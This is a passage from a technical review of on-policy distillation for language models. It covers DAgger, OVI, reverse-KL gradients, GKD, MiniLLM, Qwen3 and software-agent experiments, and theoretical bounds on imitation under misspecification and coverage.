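*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, whose lower bound covers all offline methods, introduces an online algorithm, OVI, for students that can represent the teacher's value function but perhaps not its policy. OVI trains the student one step at a time. At each step, it runs the student to collect states and gets the teacher's action in each. It then finds the candidate value function that gives the teacher's actions the largest advantage over the student's, makes the student more likely to choose actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. Once no candidate gives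 the teacher much of an advantage, the true value function does not either, so the student's loss is small by the performance difference lemma.

In tests on four simple control tasks, the teacher's network had 64 units in each of its two hidden layers, and the students' had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well at 64 units but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI performed well even at 2. Since DAgger is also online, interaction alone does not explain the difference. OVI's guarantee requires a number of teacher queries that grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so it is weak for long episodes.

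**Value feedback.** A teacher may be able to rate every available action instead of just choosing one. Foster and colleagues alter the two-step example so that recovery also involves N actions, half of them good. One report from the teacher in the bad state identifies all the good actions, whereas learning the teacher's distribution from single choices takes a number of episodes proportional to N. This lower bound has the same restriction on the student's final policy. Adding such reports to offline demonstrations does not help, because the demonstrations never reach the bad state.

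**Exploration.** An online student can also look for states that reveal what kind of teacher it has. Foster and colleagues add an action to the example with common and rare starting states. It leads from the common state to a new one, where the two candidate teachers behave differently. Neither teacher ever takes this action, but a student that does can identify its teacher with one question. In text, this would be like writing an unusual opening to see how the teacher continues it. DAgger gains nothing from the extra action in this example, because it only runs policies that resemble the candidate teachers and so never reaches the new state.

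## How is a student taught on its own outputs, and what does that gain?

The usual method is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token of the student's own text. In the best-known comparison, distillation raised maths scores more than reinforcement learning, at a tenth of the cost. The gain over offline training with the same teacher varies more. On-policy training roughly doubled the improvement in an early study of small models, but added only 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points in a recent study of software agents.

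### The algorithm

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from an AI company, gives a simple version. One update works as follows:

1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the log-probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the responses and reports the log-probability it would have given each of the same tokens.
3. The program gives each token an advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than expected: Aₕ = log T(aₕ | sₕ) − log S(aₕ | sₕ).
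4. A policy gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the token's advantage is 0.59. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9. The updated student then writes new responses.

The smaller student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. The teacher can score a whole response in one pass, whereas writing it would take one pass per token. The method also fits easily into existing reinforcement learning code, which often penalises a model for drifting from a reference model. Thinking Machines needed to change only one line, replacing the reference model with the teacher.

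One of its examples is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading steps but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Each score therefore measures whether a token is a likely continuation of what the student has already written, not whether it is correct.

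A score for one sampled token also carries less information than the teacher's full distribution. Song and Zheng explain that when an update suppresses a token, it raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so a token the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes has its logit raised very little. Comparing full distributions avoids this problem.

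### The gradient of reverse KL

The algorithm is an approximate way to minimise the reverse KL between whole responses, KL(S ‖ T). We can derive the exact gradient of this KL in four steps.

1. Reverse KL is the sum over responses of S(y | x) log(S(y | x)/T(y | x)). Changing the student's weights changes both the factor S(y | x) and the logarithm. The change in the logarithm contributes nothing overall, because the student's probabilities always sum to 1.
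2. The gradient of S(y | x) equals S(y | x) times the gradient of log S(y | x). This turns the sum into an average over the student's own responses:

   −∇KL(S ‖ T) = average over y from S of [ log(T(y | x)/S(y | x)) × ∇log S(y | x) ].

3. Both factors are sums over tokens. The log-ratio is the sum of all the advantages Aₖ, and the gradient is the sum of the terms gₕ = ∇log S(aₕ | sₕ). Multiplying them pairs every token's advantage with every token's gradient.
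4. Pairs in which the advantage belongs to an earlier token average to zero. That advantage is already fixed when the student chooses token h, and gₕ averages to zero over the choice.

What remains is

−∇KL(S ‖ T) = average of Σₕ (Aₕ + Aₕ₊₁ + … up to the last token) × gₕ.

So each token gets credit for its own advantage and all the later ones. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can reduce the later terms by multiplying Aₖ by γ^(k−h). Thinking Machines sets γ to zero, which leaves only Aₕ × gₕ. Training still corrects every token in the states the student reaches, but it doesn't account for how an early token affects which states come next.

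Suppose a student and its teacher each begin a proof by induction half the time and by contradiction half the time. After "induction", the student matches the teacher perfectly. After "contradiction", the rest of its proof has a reverse KL of 2, which no training can remove. The exact gradient would make the student choose induction about 88% of the time, which minimises the total reverse KL. With γ = 0, the gradient ignores the later terms, so both first choices have an advantage of zero and the student keeps choosing contradiction half the time. If training could remove the later mismatch, both gradients would lead to the same final policy, an even split. Song and Zheng cite a proof that the simplified gradient can give no credit to an important early decision when the policy class is restricted.

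Developers accept this loss because the later terms are noisy. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) model each token's advantage as a true value plus independent noise whose typical size grows in proportion to the token's position. The expected squared error in the first token's total then grows with the cube of the response length, whereas with noise of constant size it would grow only in proportion to length. They also trained a simulated agent to head for one target, then distilled into it a teacher that headed for another. Both gradients worked when the targets were 30 or 45 degrees apart, but only the version with γ = 0 stayed stable at 60 degrees or more.

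Thinking Machines likewise found no benefit from a discount factor above zero. But Song and Zheng describe experiments in which full credit produced very large gradients and quickly reduced the variety of the student's text, while an intermediate value did better. The best setting probably depends on how reliable the teacher's later scores are.

### ImitKD, GKD and MiniLLM

Three earlier methods differ in who writes the training text, which divergence they use and how they assign credit. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020), Lin and colleagues built ImitKD on DAgger, tested it on text-to-text tasks and suggested large language models as a future use. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues generalised the idea as GKD in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). *MiniLLM* (2023) instead minimises reverse KL over whole responses, so that a small student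 concentrates on the teacher's main modes.

| Method | Who writes the text | Divergence | Credit for later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImitKD | The student for half, a fixed dataset for the rest | Forward KL per token | No |
| GKD | The student for a chosen share, a fixed dataset for the rest | Forward KL, reverse KL or a blend, per token | No |
| MiniLLM | The student, with the teacher mixed in | Reverse KL of whole responses | Yes |
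| Thinking Machines | The student | Reverse KL, estimated from the sampled token | No |

For each update, GKD chooses at random, with a set probability, whether the batch comes from the student or from the dataset. It then compares the student's and teacher's next-token distributions at every position and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. It treats the text as fixed, so no gradient flows through the sampling. Agarwal and colleagues say this makes training stable and computationally efficient. The student has to write reasonably well from the start, so they use one that has had supervised fine-tuning.

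The GKD experiments used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Fully on-policy GKD's gains over the starting students were 2.1 times those of the offline methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. All the methods had the same teacher and starting students, so this is a fairly direct comparison of offline and online imitation. The best divergence depended on the task. The main comparison used forward KL for summarisation and arithmetic, and it worked well even though its per-token values don't add up to a forward KL between whole responses when the student writes the text.

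MiniLLM keeps the later terms of the gradient, so it has to control their noise. According to Song and Zheng, it computes the current token's term exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and estimates only the later terms from samples. It also lets the teacher influence the sampling and corrects for response length. If either of these two measures is missing, the reverse KL can keep falling while the student learns to write short, repetitive or meaningless text.

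GKD is close to DAgger, since the student visits the states and the teacher's probabilities serve as the labels. But GKD uses a fresh batch for each update instead of retraining on all the earlier data, so DAgger's "follow the leader" guarantee does not directly apply. MiniLLM differs more from DAgger because it also trains the student to avoid states where it will disagree with the teacher, whereas DAgger treats the states it has collected as given. Thinking Machines cites DAgger as an inspiration, though its teacher scores the student's token instead of supplying one of its own.

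### Qwen3 and the comparison with reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation became prominent through Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The smaller models first learned from text written by larger ones, then wrote their own responses and trained to match a larger model's probabilities on those responses. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this second stage with reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter student. The scores on AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions a year, are averages over 64 attempts at each question.

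| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

Both second stages started from the same model and used only maths and code prompts. Distillation also scored higher on a coding test, 60.3 against 52.9. But it relied on a much stronger teacher, and the 1,800 hours don't include the compute used to train that teacher. The two candidate teachers scored 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024, so the student was still behind. The results show that distillation can pass on ability with little compute once a good teacher exists, but not how far the student would have got with another 1,800 hours of training on teacher-written text.

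The Qwen team also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it at 90.0%. The test has 30 questions, so the student gained one, going from 27 to 28, and it also gained one on AIME 2025.

### The estimated saving of 9 to 30 times

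Thinking Machines set out to replicate the result and compare on-policy distillation with more supervised fine-tuning. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with responses from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%.

Thinking Machines estimated how much fine-tuning would be needed to reach the same score, rather than running the baseline that far. The baseline's score had been rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending the line suggested that 70% would take about 2 million prompts. Fine-tuning on that many would take about nine times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's responses already existed, and about thirty times as much if the teacher still had to generate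 them. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the trend might not hold that far. If fine-tuning levelled off earlier, the saving from distillation would be larger.

The two methods also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the text for fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's text because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model Thinking Machines had planned to use. (The cost estimate still assumes the larger model.) Some of the difference in results could therefore come from a teacher that suited the student better. Fine-tuning can also reach scores well above 70%. The post mentions an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained by large-scale offline distillation on an unknown number of prompts, that scored 86%.

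A second experiment avoids the extrapolation by using reinforcement learning as the baseline. Thinking Machines trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's score in under 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that, with shorter responses and smaller batches also counted, teaching the copy took 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning run. The reinforcement learning run involved searching for a good policy with one reward per response, while the copy learned from a teacher that already had such a policy and scored every token the copy produced.

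The student's own text can also make up for a lack of prompts. In another run, the student trained on a single maths problem for 20 steps, writing 5,120 responses to it in total, and came close to its teacher's AIME score.

On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that other training has damaged. After Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the teacher brought it back to 83%. The score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

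The advantage does not extend to every kind of training. Song and Zheng describe a pretraining comparison in which MiniLLM did worse than ordinary next-token prediction with the same total computation. Running the teacher used computation that could have gone to more updates to the student.

### Training on the beginning of each response

With γ = 0, a token's score does not depend on anything after it, so the student need not finish its response during training. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer cannot stop early. Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested how much of each response the student had to write, using students and teachers with 1.5 billion parameters and a maximum length of 15,360 tokens. The scores below are averages over three maths tests, on which the students always wrote full responses.

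| Part of the maximum length used in training | First student | Hours | Second student | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |
| Short at first, then gradually longer | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |

The first 1,536 tokens were enough for one student and nearly enough for the other. The researchers tested whether good openings alone explained this by having the first student, before training, continue from openings the teacher wrote. Its score improved only modestly, so training on openings must also have changed how the student wrote the rest. They also trained on one tenth of each response at a time. The early and middle parts helped most, and training on some late parts left the student worse than before.

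These results fit better with the idea that on-policy distillation teaches a student general habits of reasoning that already appear in its first steps than with the idea that it mainly teaches the student to recover from errors that have built up over a long response. If recovery were the main benefit, leaving out the last 90% of the response should have removed most of the gain.

Early stopping fails when later steps need skills that the early steps do not show. In a simulated task where an agent had to steer around an obstacle, training on the first 25% of each episode gave a 93% success rate, but training on the first 20% gave 0%. Gradually lengthening the episodes gave 100%, as did training on full episodes. Song and Zheng report another study in which gradual lengthening cut the training time of an 8-billion-parameter language model student from 148.3 hours to 53.0 and changed its accuracy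 by no more than half a percentage point. Training on very short openings made a weaker student less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### DAgger for software agents

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often do not provide. It also works poorly if the student's early attempts are so bad that the teacher has little useful to score. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by returning to the original DAgger algorithm. The agents in the study fix bugs in real software over many turns, and in each turn they may reason before using a tool.

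As in the original, the teacher labels every state. At each turn, the agent randomly carries out either the teacher's action or the student's. It uses the teacher's action often in early rounds, so that it reaches useful states, and less often later. The student learns from the labels by ordinary next-token prediction, so the teacher only has to supply text. In a variant, the student acts alone for the first part of the task and the teacher finishes it.

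Li and colleagues show that this and three other methods all raise the log-probability of an action in a state, multiplied by a weight. The methods differ in where the state, action and weight come from.

| Method | Who reaches the states | Who chooses the action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Advantage based on the reward |
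| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | log T − log S |
| DAgger-style training | Student and teacher | Teacher | 1 |

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The evaluation used 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which the agent's fix must pass the project's tests.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
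|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Unlike Qwen3's comparison, this one includes a baseline of supervised fine-tuning with the same teacher. Any kind of imitation produced most of the improvement. DAgger-style training scored 4.4 points higher than fine-tuning for the smaller student and 6.4 points higher for the larger one. It led on-policy distillation by 17 or 18 of the 466 test tasks at each size, which is suggestive but not large. The reinforcement learning result is a weak baseline because it used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available.

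Li and colleagues also measured reverse KL per token on text from the 4B student's own attempts. During fine-tuning it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger-style training it stayed near 0.10. The rise during fine-tuning is modest, but imitation theory predicts this pattern when a student trains only on its teacher's states.

### Adoption and multiple teachers

Several model developers have made on-policy distillation part of their standard training. Alibaba used the same two stages for the smaller models in its next vision-language family, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Zhang, Chai and colleagues also list Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation.

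Some developers use it to combine specialists. They train separate models for areas such as maths, code and following instructions, then distil them all into one student. Song and Zheng describe three versions from 2026:

- **MiMo-V2-Flash** adds the log-ratio from a specialist to an advantage based on whether the student's answer succeeded.
- **Nemotron-Cascade 2** takes its teachers from earlier stages of its own training, choosing versions that were strong in particular areas, to rebalance its abilities after a series of reinforcement learning stages.
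- **DeepSeek-V4** learns from more than ten specialists and compares full distributions over the vocabulary. To save memory, the system stores each teacher's last internal values and recomputes the probabilities from them when needed.

The simplest way to choose among specialists is by topic, so that the maths specialist scores responses to maths prompts. If several teachers score the same response, the direction of KL determines how their probabilities combine. For whole responses, forward KL leads to the ordinary average, and reverse KL to the geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one teacher gives a response probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.25, but the geometric mean before rescaling is only 0.007. With reverse KL, a single teacher can therefore almost rule out a response by giving it a very low probability.

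Giving each area the same number of prompts does not guarantee it an equal share of the training either. In one project that Song and Zheng describe, instruction following made up about a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the scored tokens, because maths and code responses were so much longer. They also report a controlled comparison of distillation with averaging the specialists' weights and with training one model on all the rewards together. Average scores were similar, but distillation preserved the specialists' strengths more consistently. The distillation stage used less than a fifth as much compute as reinforcement learning in each area, but with the specialists' training included, the total was 14% to 19% higher.

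## What changes when the student cannot reproduce its teacher?

The guarantee for behaviour cloning in the realizable case assumes that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's policy. When a small model learns from a much larger one, there is almost certainly no such setting, so the student can only approximate its teacher, and different training methods lead to different approximations. This misspecification is the first proposed source of the gains from on-policy distillation. Unlike compounding error, it can make offline training fail even when the whole response counts as a single action.

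### What next-token training can lose

A misspecified student cannot match its teacher, so the fair comparison is with the best policy in its own class. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance D between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole responses. They look for guarantees of the form

D(trained student, teacher) ≤ C × D(best available student, teacher) + sampling error,

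where the sampling error shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. If C is 1, a student with enough data gets as close to the teacher as its policy class allows. For next-token training, C can be of order H log W. Here W is the largest ratio between the probability the teacher gives a token and the probability a student in the class gives it.

One of their constructions shows how this happens. Suppose responses are 1,000 tokens long, the only tokens are "a" and "b", and the student can learn only two policies, A and B.

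| Prompt | Share of prompts | Teacher writes | Student A writes | Student B writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 77% | All "a" | All "a" | All "a" |
| Occasional | 23% | All "a" | All "a" | First token "b" 20% of the time, then all "a" |
| Rare | 0.01% | All "b" | Each token "b" with probability 0.1 | All "b" |

Student A departs from the teacher only on the rare prompts, or 0.01% of the time, while student B departs from it 4.6% of the time. But on a rare prompt, each of the teacher's 1,000 tokens adds 2.3 to student A's loss, for a total of about 2,300. Averaged over all prompts, student A's loss is 0.23 and student B's is 0.05. Next-token training with plenty of data therefore selects student B, even though its squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is about 240 times student A's. If student A never wrote "b" at all, its loss would be infinite, and no finite C would cover such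 cases.

A different way of choosing a student avoids the problem. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares candidate policies in pairs. For each recorded response, let q be the probability under one candidate divided by the probability under its rival. The candidate's penalty is

(1 − √q) / (1 + √q),

which always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator picks the candidate whose worst total penalty against any rival is lowest. In the example, student A's penalty against student B is about 1 on a rare prompt and −0.056 on an occasional one. The average over all prompts is −0.013, so student A wins. A single response can never add more than 1, however long it is. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is then a constant that does not depend on H.

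The ρ-estimator is impractical for training a neural network because it involves two nested searches over the policy class and a product over all the tokens of each response. However, using it to choose from a short list of trained models takes little compute. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose training several students by next-token prediction on separate parts of the data and using the estimator to choose among them. This makes a bad result less likely but does not remove the factor of H. If the teacher's probabilities are available, as they often are in distillation, mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm removes the dependence on W. The factor is then of order H log(Hn) for n demonstrations.

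Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the factor of H is hard to avoid. If a student has a separate policy for each step, any method that fits the steps in order, without looking ahead, can produce a student whose distance from the teacher is of order H times that of the best student, even with unlimited data. This includes forward training, the online method that preceded DAgger, so interaction with the teacher does not by itself remove the factor. However, the best student in their proof is only 2^(−H) from the teacher, and H times that is negligible for long responses. They leave open whether other online algorithms can do better.

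Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient algorithm can keep C constant, or even limit its growth to a power of log H, for a simple class of models that apply a softmax to a linear function of fixed features. A factor such as √H remains possible. This result applies only when the student sees the teacher's responses but not its probabilities.

### Why KL gives a different answer

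*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) replaces Hellinger distance with forward KL on both sides of the guarantee. This removes the factor of H, and C is then a constant for ordinary next-token training.

In the example, the teacher's responses have no randomness, so each student's average loss equals its forward KL from the teacher, which is 0.23 for student A and 0.05 for student B. Student B is the best available student by this measure, so next-token training, which minimises forward KL, correctly selects it.

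Xu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the chain rule holds exactly for KL but not for squared Hellinger distance. On a rare prompt, student A's per-token squared Hellinger distances add up to more than 1,300, but the distance for the whole response cannot exceed 2. The whole-response distance counts a response with a thousand errors as one wrong response, whereas the next-token loss adds a penalty for each error.

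The dependence on H also moves from one part of the guarantee to the other. The table gives orders of magnitude for a student that applies one of m candidate rules at every step, and it omits the terms for probability ratios.

| Distance | Factor C for next-token training | Sampling error after n demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | H | log m / n |
| Forward KL | Constant | H log m / n |

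Xu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the sampling error in KL, so no algorithm can remove that H. They still prefer KL, because more data reduces sampling error but not C, and because developers minimise KL in practice.

The two results are consistent, but the Hellinger result is more informative about a student's return. A constant multiple of the smallest available KL can still be large, because KL can exceed squared Hellinger distance by a factor of order H log W. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a student with forward KL of K from its teacher can lose at most √(K/2). This bound is 0.34 for student A and 0.16 for student B, but the most they can lose is 0.0001 and 0.046 respectively, so the KL bounds rank them in the wrong order. Next-token training therefore may not find the student with the best return, even though the KL result has no factor of H.

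Neither result explains why on-policy distillation would help, since both concern learning from the teacher's responses.

### Teachers from the student's own base model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a student's ability to represent its teacher matters in practice. In their realizable setup, where a model trained with reinforcement learning teaches a fresh copy of its base model, they compared SFT with on-policy distillation on three tasks. On two of them, they also tried SFT on responses that the student might not be able to represent.

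| Task | Base model | Source of responses the student might not represent |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ground-truth solutions |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | Llama-3.2-3B, first fine-tuned on reasoning examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model |
| DeepScaleR, harder maths | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For 8, 3, 2, 1 and a target of 24, one answer is 8 × 3 × (2 − 1).

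On all three tasks, SFT matched the representable teacher, and on-policy distillation improved neither the final accuracy nor the speed of training. Foster and colleagues' theorem does not cover the result on speed, since it concerns the number of demonstrations, not how quickly training finds a good policy. With the other sources of responses, SFT fell well short. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp answers over 95% of GSM8K questions correctly, but students trained on its solutions scored far lower.

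The choice of teacher also affected how well the students generalised and how much they forgot. Zhang and colleagues tested Countdown students on larger numbers than they had seen in training. Students of the representable teacher did about as well as the teacher under both training methods, while SFT on the ground-truth solutions did much worse. During GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5 points with the representable teacher and by more than 2 points with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Earlier researchers had attributed poor generalisation and forgetting to SFT itself. Here only the responses changed, which is good evidence that the training data is responsible.

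The evidence about on-policy distillation is weaker because these experiments did not test it with sources the student cannot represent. They show that SFT leaves a gap in that case, but not whether on-policy distillation closes it. Li and colleagues' comparison of software agents used a larger teacher for both methods, and on-policy distillation performed only slightly better than SFT.

The experiments also changed both whether the student could represent the teacher and how similar their responses were. A teacher made by reinforcement learning from the student's base model is representable and already writes much like the student. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compares such a pair with a teacher and student from different model families. In the first pair, the two models' log-probabilities on the student's text stayed closely correlated throughout training. In the second, the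 log-probabilities showed a gap before distillation began. SFT may therefore have worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because the teacher's responses were similar to the student's, not because the student could represent the teacher. Testing a teacher with the student's architecture but a very different style of response would help to separate these explanations.

The finding suggests another reading of the Thinking Machines experiment in which a base model quickly caught up with a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning. The base model could represent that teacher too, so SFT on the teacher's responses might have worked as well as on-policy distillation.

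### Coverage

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of offline training by coverage, which is how much probability one policy gives to the responses that a good policy would produce. Let S* be the policy with the highest expected return in the student's class, and T the teacher. The coverage coefficient is

C_cov = the largest value of S*(y | x) / T(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y.

If the teacher is optimal and the student can represent it, S* can be the teacher itself, and the coefficient is 1. If S* always gives an answer that the teacher gives only 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100.

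Zhang and colleagues prove that for any offline method, there is a problem with a horizon of 1 on which the expected loss in return after N demonstrations is at least of order

min(1, C_cov × log|Π| / N).

This holds even though the teacher and S* are both always right. There is only one step, so errors cannot build up.

The proof uses prompts with three possible responses. The first is correct, but no student can produce it. Of the other two, one is correct and one is wrong, and the student has to learn which is which. The teacher usually gives the first response and gives the other correct one with probability 1/C_cov. A teacher model might behave like this on maths problems if it almost always wrote two dense lines that a small model could not produce, and only occasionally wrote out every step.

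Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts of this kind and C_cov is 100. After 10,000 demonstrations, or ten per prompt on average, the student has not seen the response it needs for about 90% of the prompts. It has to guess on those, so it is wrong about 45% of the time. After 100,000 demonstrations, it is wrong 18% of the time. If the teacher always gave the response the student could use, 10,000 demonstrations would cover nearly every prompt.

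An online student can generate one of its two possible responses and query the teacher for the probability of that response. The probability is 0.01 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so one query per prompt is enough to tell which.

Besides writing its own responses, the online student in this comparison has the advantage of receiving the teacher's probabilities, while the offline student receives only the teacher's responses. Zhang and colleagues' general guarantee for the online case does not require text from the current student. Their algorithm draws all its responses from the base model before training starts, then has the teacher score them. In this theory, the benefit therefore comes from having the teacher score responses that the student could produce, even if the current student did not produce them.

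The online guarantee depends on the base model's coverage of S* instead of the teacher's. This is an improvement only if the base model produces good responses more often than the teacher produces responses the student can use. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be common, because fine-tuning starts from the base model and usually stays close to it. But if the base model almost never writes a good response, the teacher has nothing useful to score.

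Guarantees for forward and reverse KL also differ in which model must cover the other. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) states that Xu and colleagues' guarantee for forward KL requires every student to give reasonable probability to whatever the teacher writes, while its own guarantees for reverse KL require the teacher to give reasonable probability to whatever the students write. A small student can meet the second condition more easily because it can keep to the part of the teacher's behaviour that it can reproduce.

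### When the teacher's scores pick out a good student

A student that writes its own responses also needs scores that lead it to the right ones. The teacher may give low probability to a correct response because of its style, or high probability to a wrong one that resembles its own writing. Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which this does no serious harm. They write the teacher's score for a response as a function f of its probability, and split it into three parts:

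f(T(y | x)) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).

- r(x, y) is the reward, and α, a positive number, is how strongly the score rises with it.
- h(x, y) covers everything else that affects the score, such as style or length.
- b(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response scores highest.

In on-policy distillation, f is the logarithm, and the objective also includes the entropy of the student's output. The split is always possible, because h can absorb whatever the other terms leave out. The actual condition concerns students whose average score is at most ε below that of S*. Their average h must exceed that of S* by no more than δ. In other words, a student must not be able to score well mainly by pleasing the teacher in ways that earn no reward. Any student whose average score is within ε of the highest available then satisfies

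loss in return relative to S* ≤ (ε + δ) / α.

The proof starts with the average score of S*, which exceeds the student's by at most ε. This difference equals α times the loss in return, plus the average h of S* minus the student's average h. The difference in h is at least −δ, so α times the loss is at most ε + δ.

The condition can hold in two main ways. The teacher's scores may follow the reward closely, which makes h small for every response. Or the teacher may have strong preferences that the student cannot act on. For example, a teacher may prefer short solutions, but if every successful student needs long ones, this preference hardly affects which successful student scores highest.

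A two-dimensional example shows how much the student's limitations matter. Each action is a point (x, y), and the reward is 1 if y is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Every policy draws points from a round bell curve of the same width, so policies differ only in their centres. The teacher's centre is (−2, 2), and its average reward is about 0.977. For such policies, minimising reverse KL means choosing the available centre closest to the teacher's.

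| Centres available to the student | Closest centre | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any point with x = 0 | (0, 2) | 0.977 |
| Any point with y = x | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The first student can't match the teacher's x, but x has no effect on the reward. The second can reduce its error in x only by increasing its error in y, and the resulting compromise loses almost half the reward. Its class does contain good policies, such as one centred at (2, 2) that would earn 0.977, but imitation does not select that policy because it is further from the teacher than the compromise is.

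The first student earns as much as the teacher even though its total variation distance from the teacher is 0.68. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that distance from the teacher can greatly overstate how much return the student loses. But the example gives no reason to prefer online training, because forward and reverse KL are equal for bell curves of the same width, and behaviour cloning with enough data would therefore produce the same two students.

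Language models can also differ greatly from their teachers with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 responses from each model to AIME problems. Differences in response length alone imply a total variation distance of at least 0.30, and the frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points. The student's accuracy was only 5.5 points lower. This student learned offline, so a large distance from the teacher does not mean that offline training has failed.

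Zhang and colleagues also tested the condition on two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and each result averages scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 across three training runs.

| Training | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 25.0% |
| On-policy distillation from R1-Distill-7B | 27.1% |
| On-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 32.8% |

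To estimate the bound, they used 162 saved versions of the student from the six runs as a stand-in for the policy class. For each teacher, they measured how far a version could fall short in accuracy while still scoring well. At every value of ε, the bound was much smaller for the Skywork teacher, which had produced the better students.

The agreement is encouraging but limited. The estimate uses the accuracy of students that had already been trained, so it can explain the difference only after the fact. The comparison includes only two teachers, and many other differences between them could account for the result. Zhang and colleagues also did not use SFT to train students on either teacher's responses, so the comparison shows that the choice of teacher matters for on-policy distillation but doesn't show whether on-policy distillation is better than SFT.

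The result fits an older finding that very capable teachers can produce worse students than weaker teachers do. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reviews the earlier studies that reported this. One remedy was to train a "teacher assistant" of intermediate ability and have the student learn from that. The paper extends this work to on-policy distillation, where a large gap in ability can still cause problems even though the student writes the text.

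### Learning the teacher's values

A student that cannot represent its teacher's policy may still be able to represent the teacher's value function, the Q(s, a) in the performance difference lemma. For a maths problem where only the final answer is rewarded, Q(s, a) is the probability that the teacher would reach the right answer if it continued from the text so far, s, with token a added.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* describes two situations in which value functions are simpler than policies. In one, several actions are equally good and the teacher chooses among them by a complicated rule. A student that copies the policy has to learn that rule, whereas the value function only has to identify the good actions. In the other, the teacher's choices depend on details that do not affect the return. For example, a writer might choose between "big" and "large" according to the sound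 of the previous sentence. In a constructed family of problems of this kind, any policy class that includes every possible teacher is exponentially large, but a value function with two parameters is enough for all of them.

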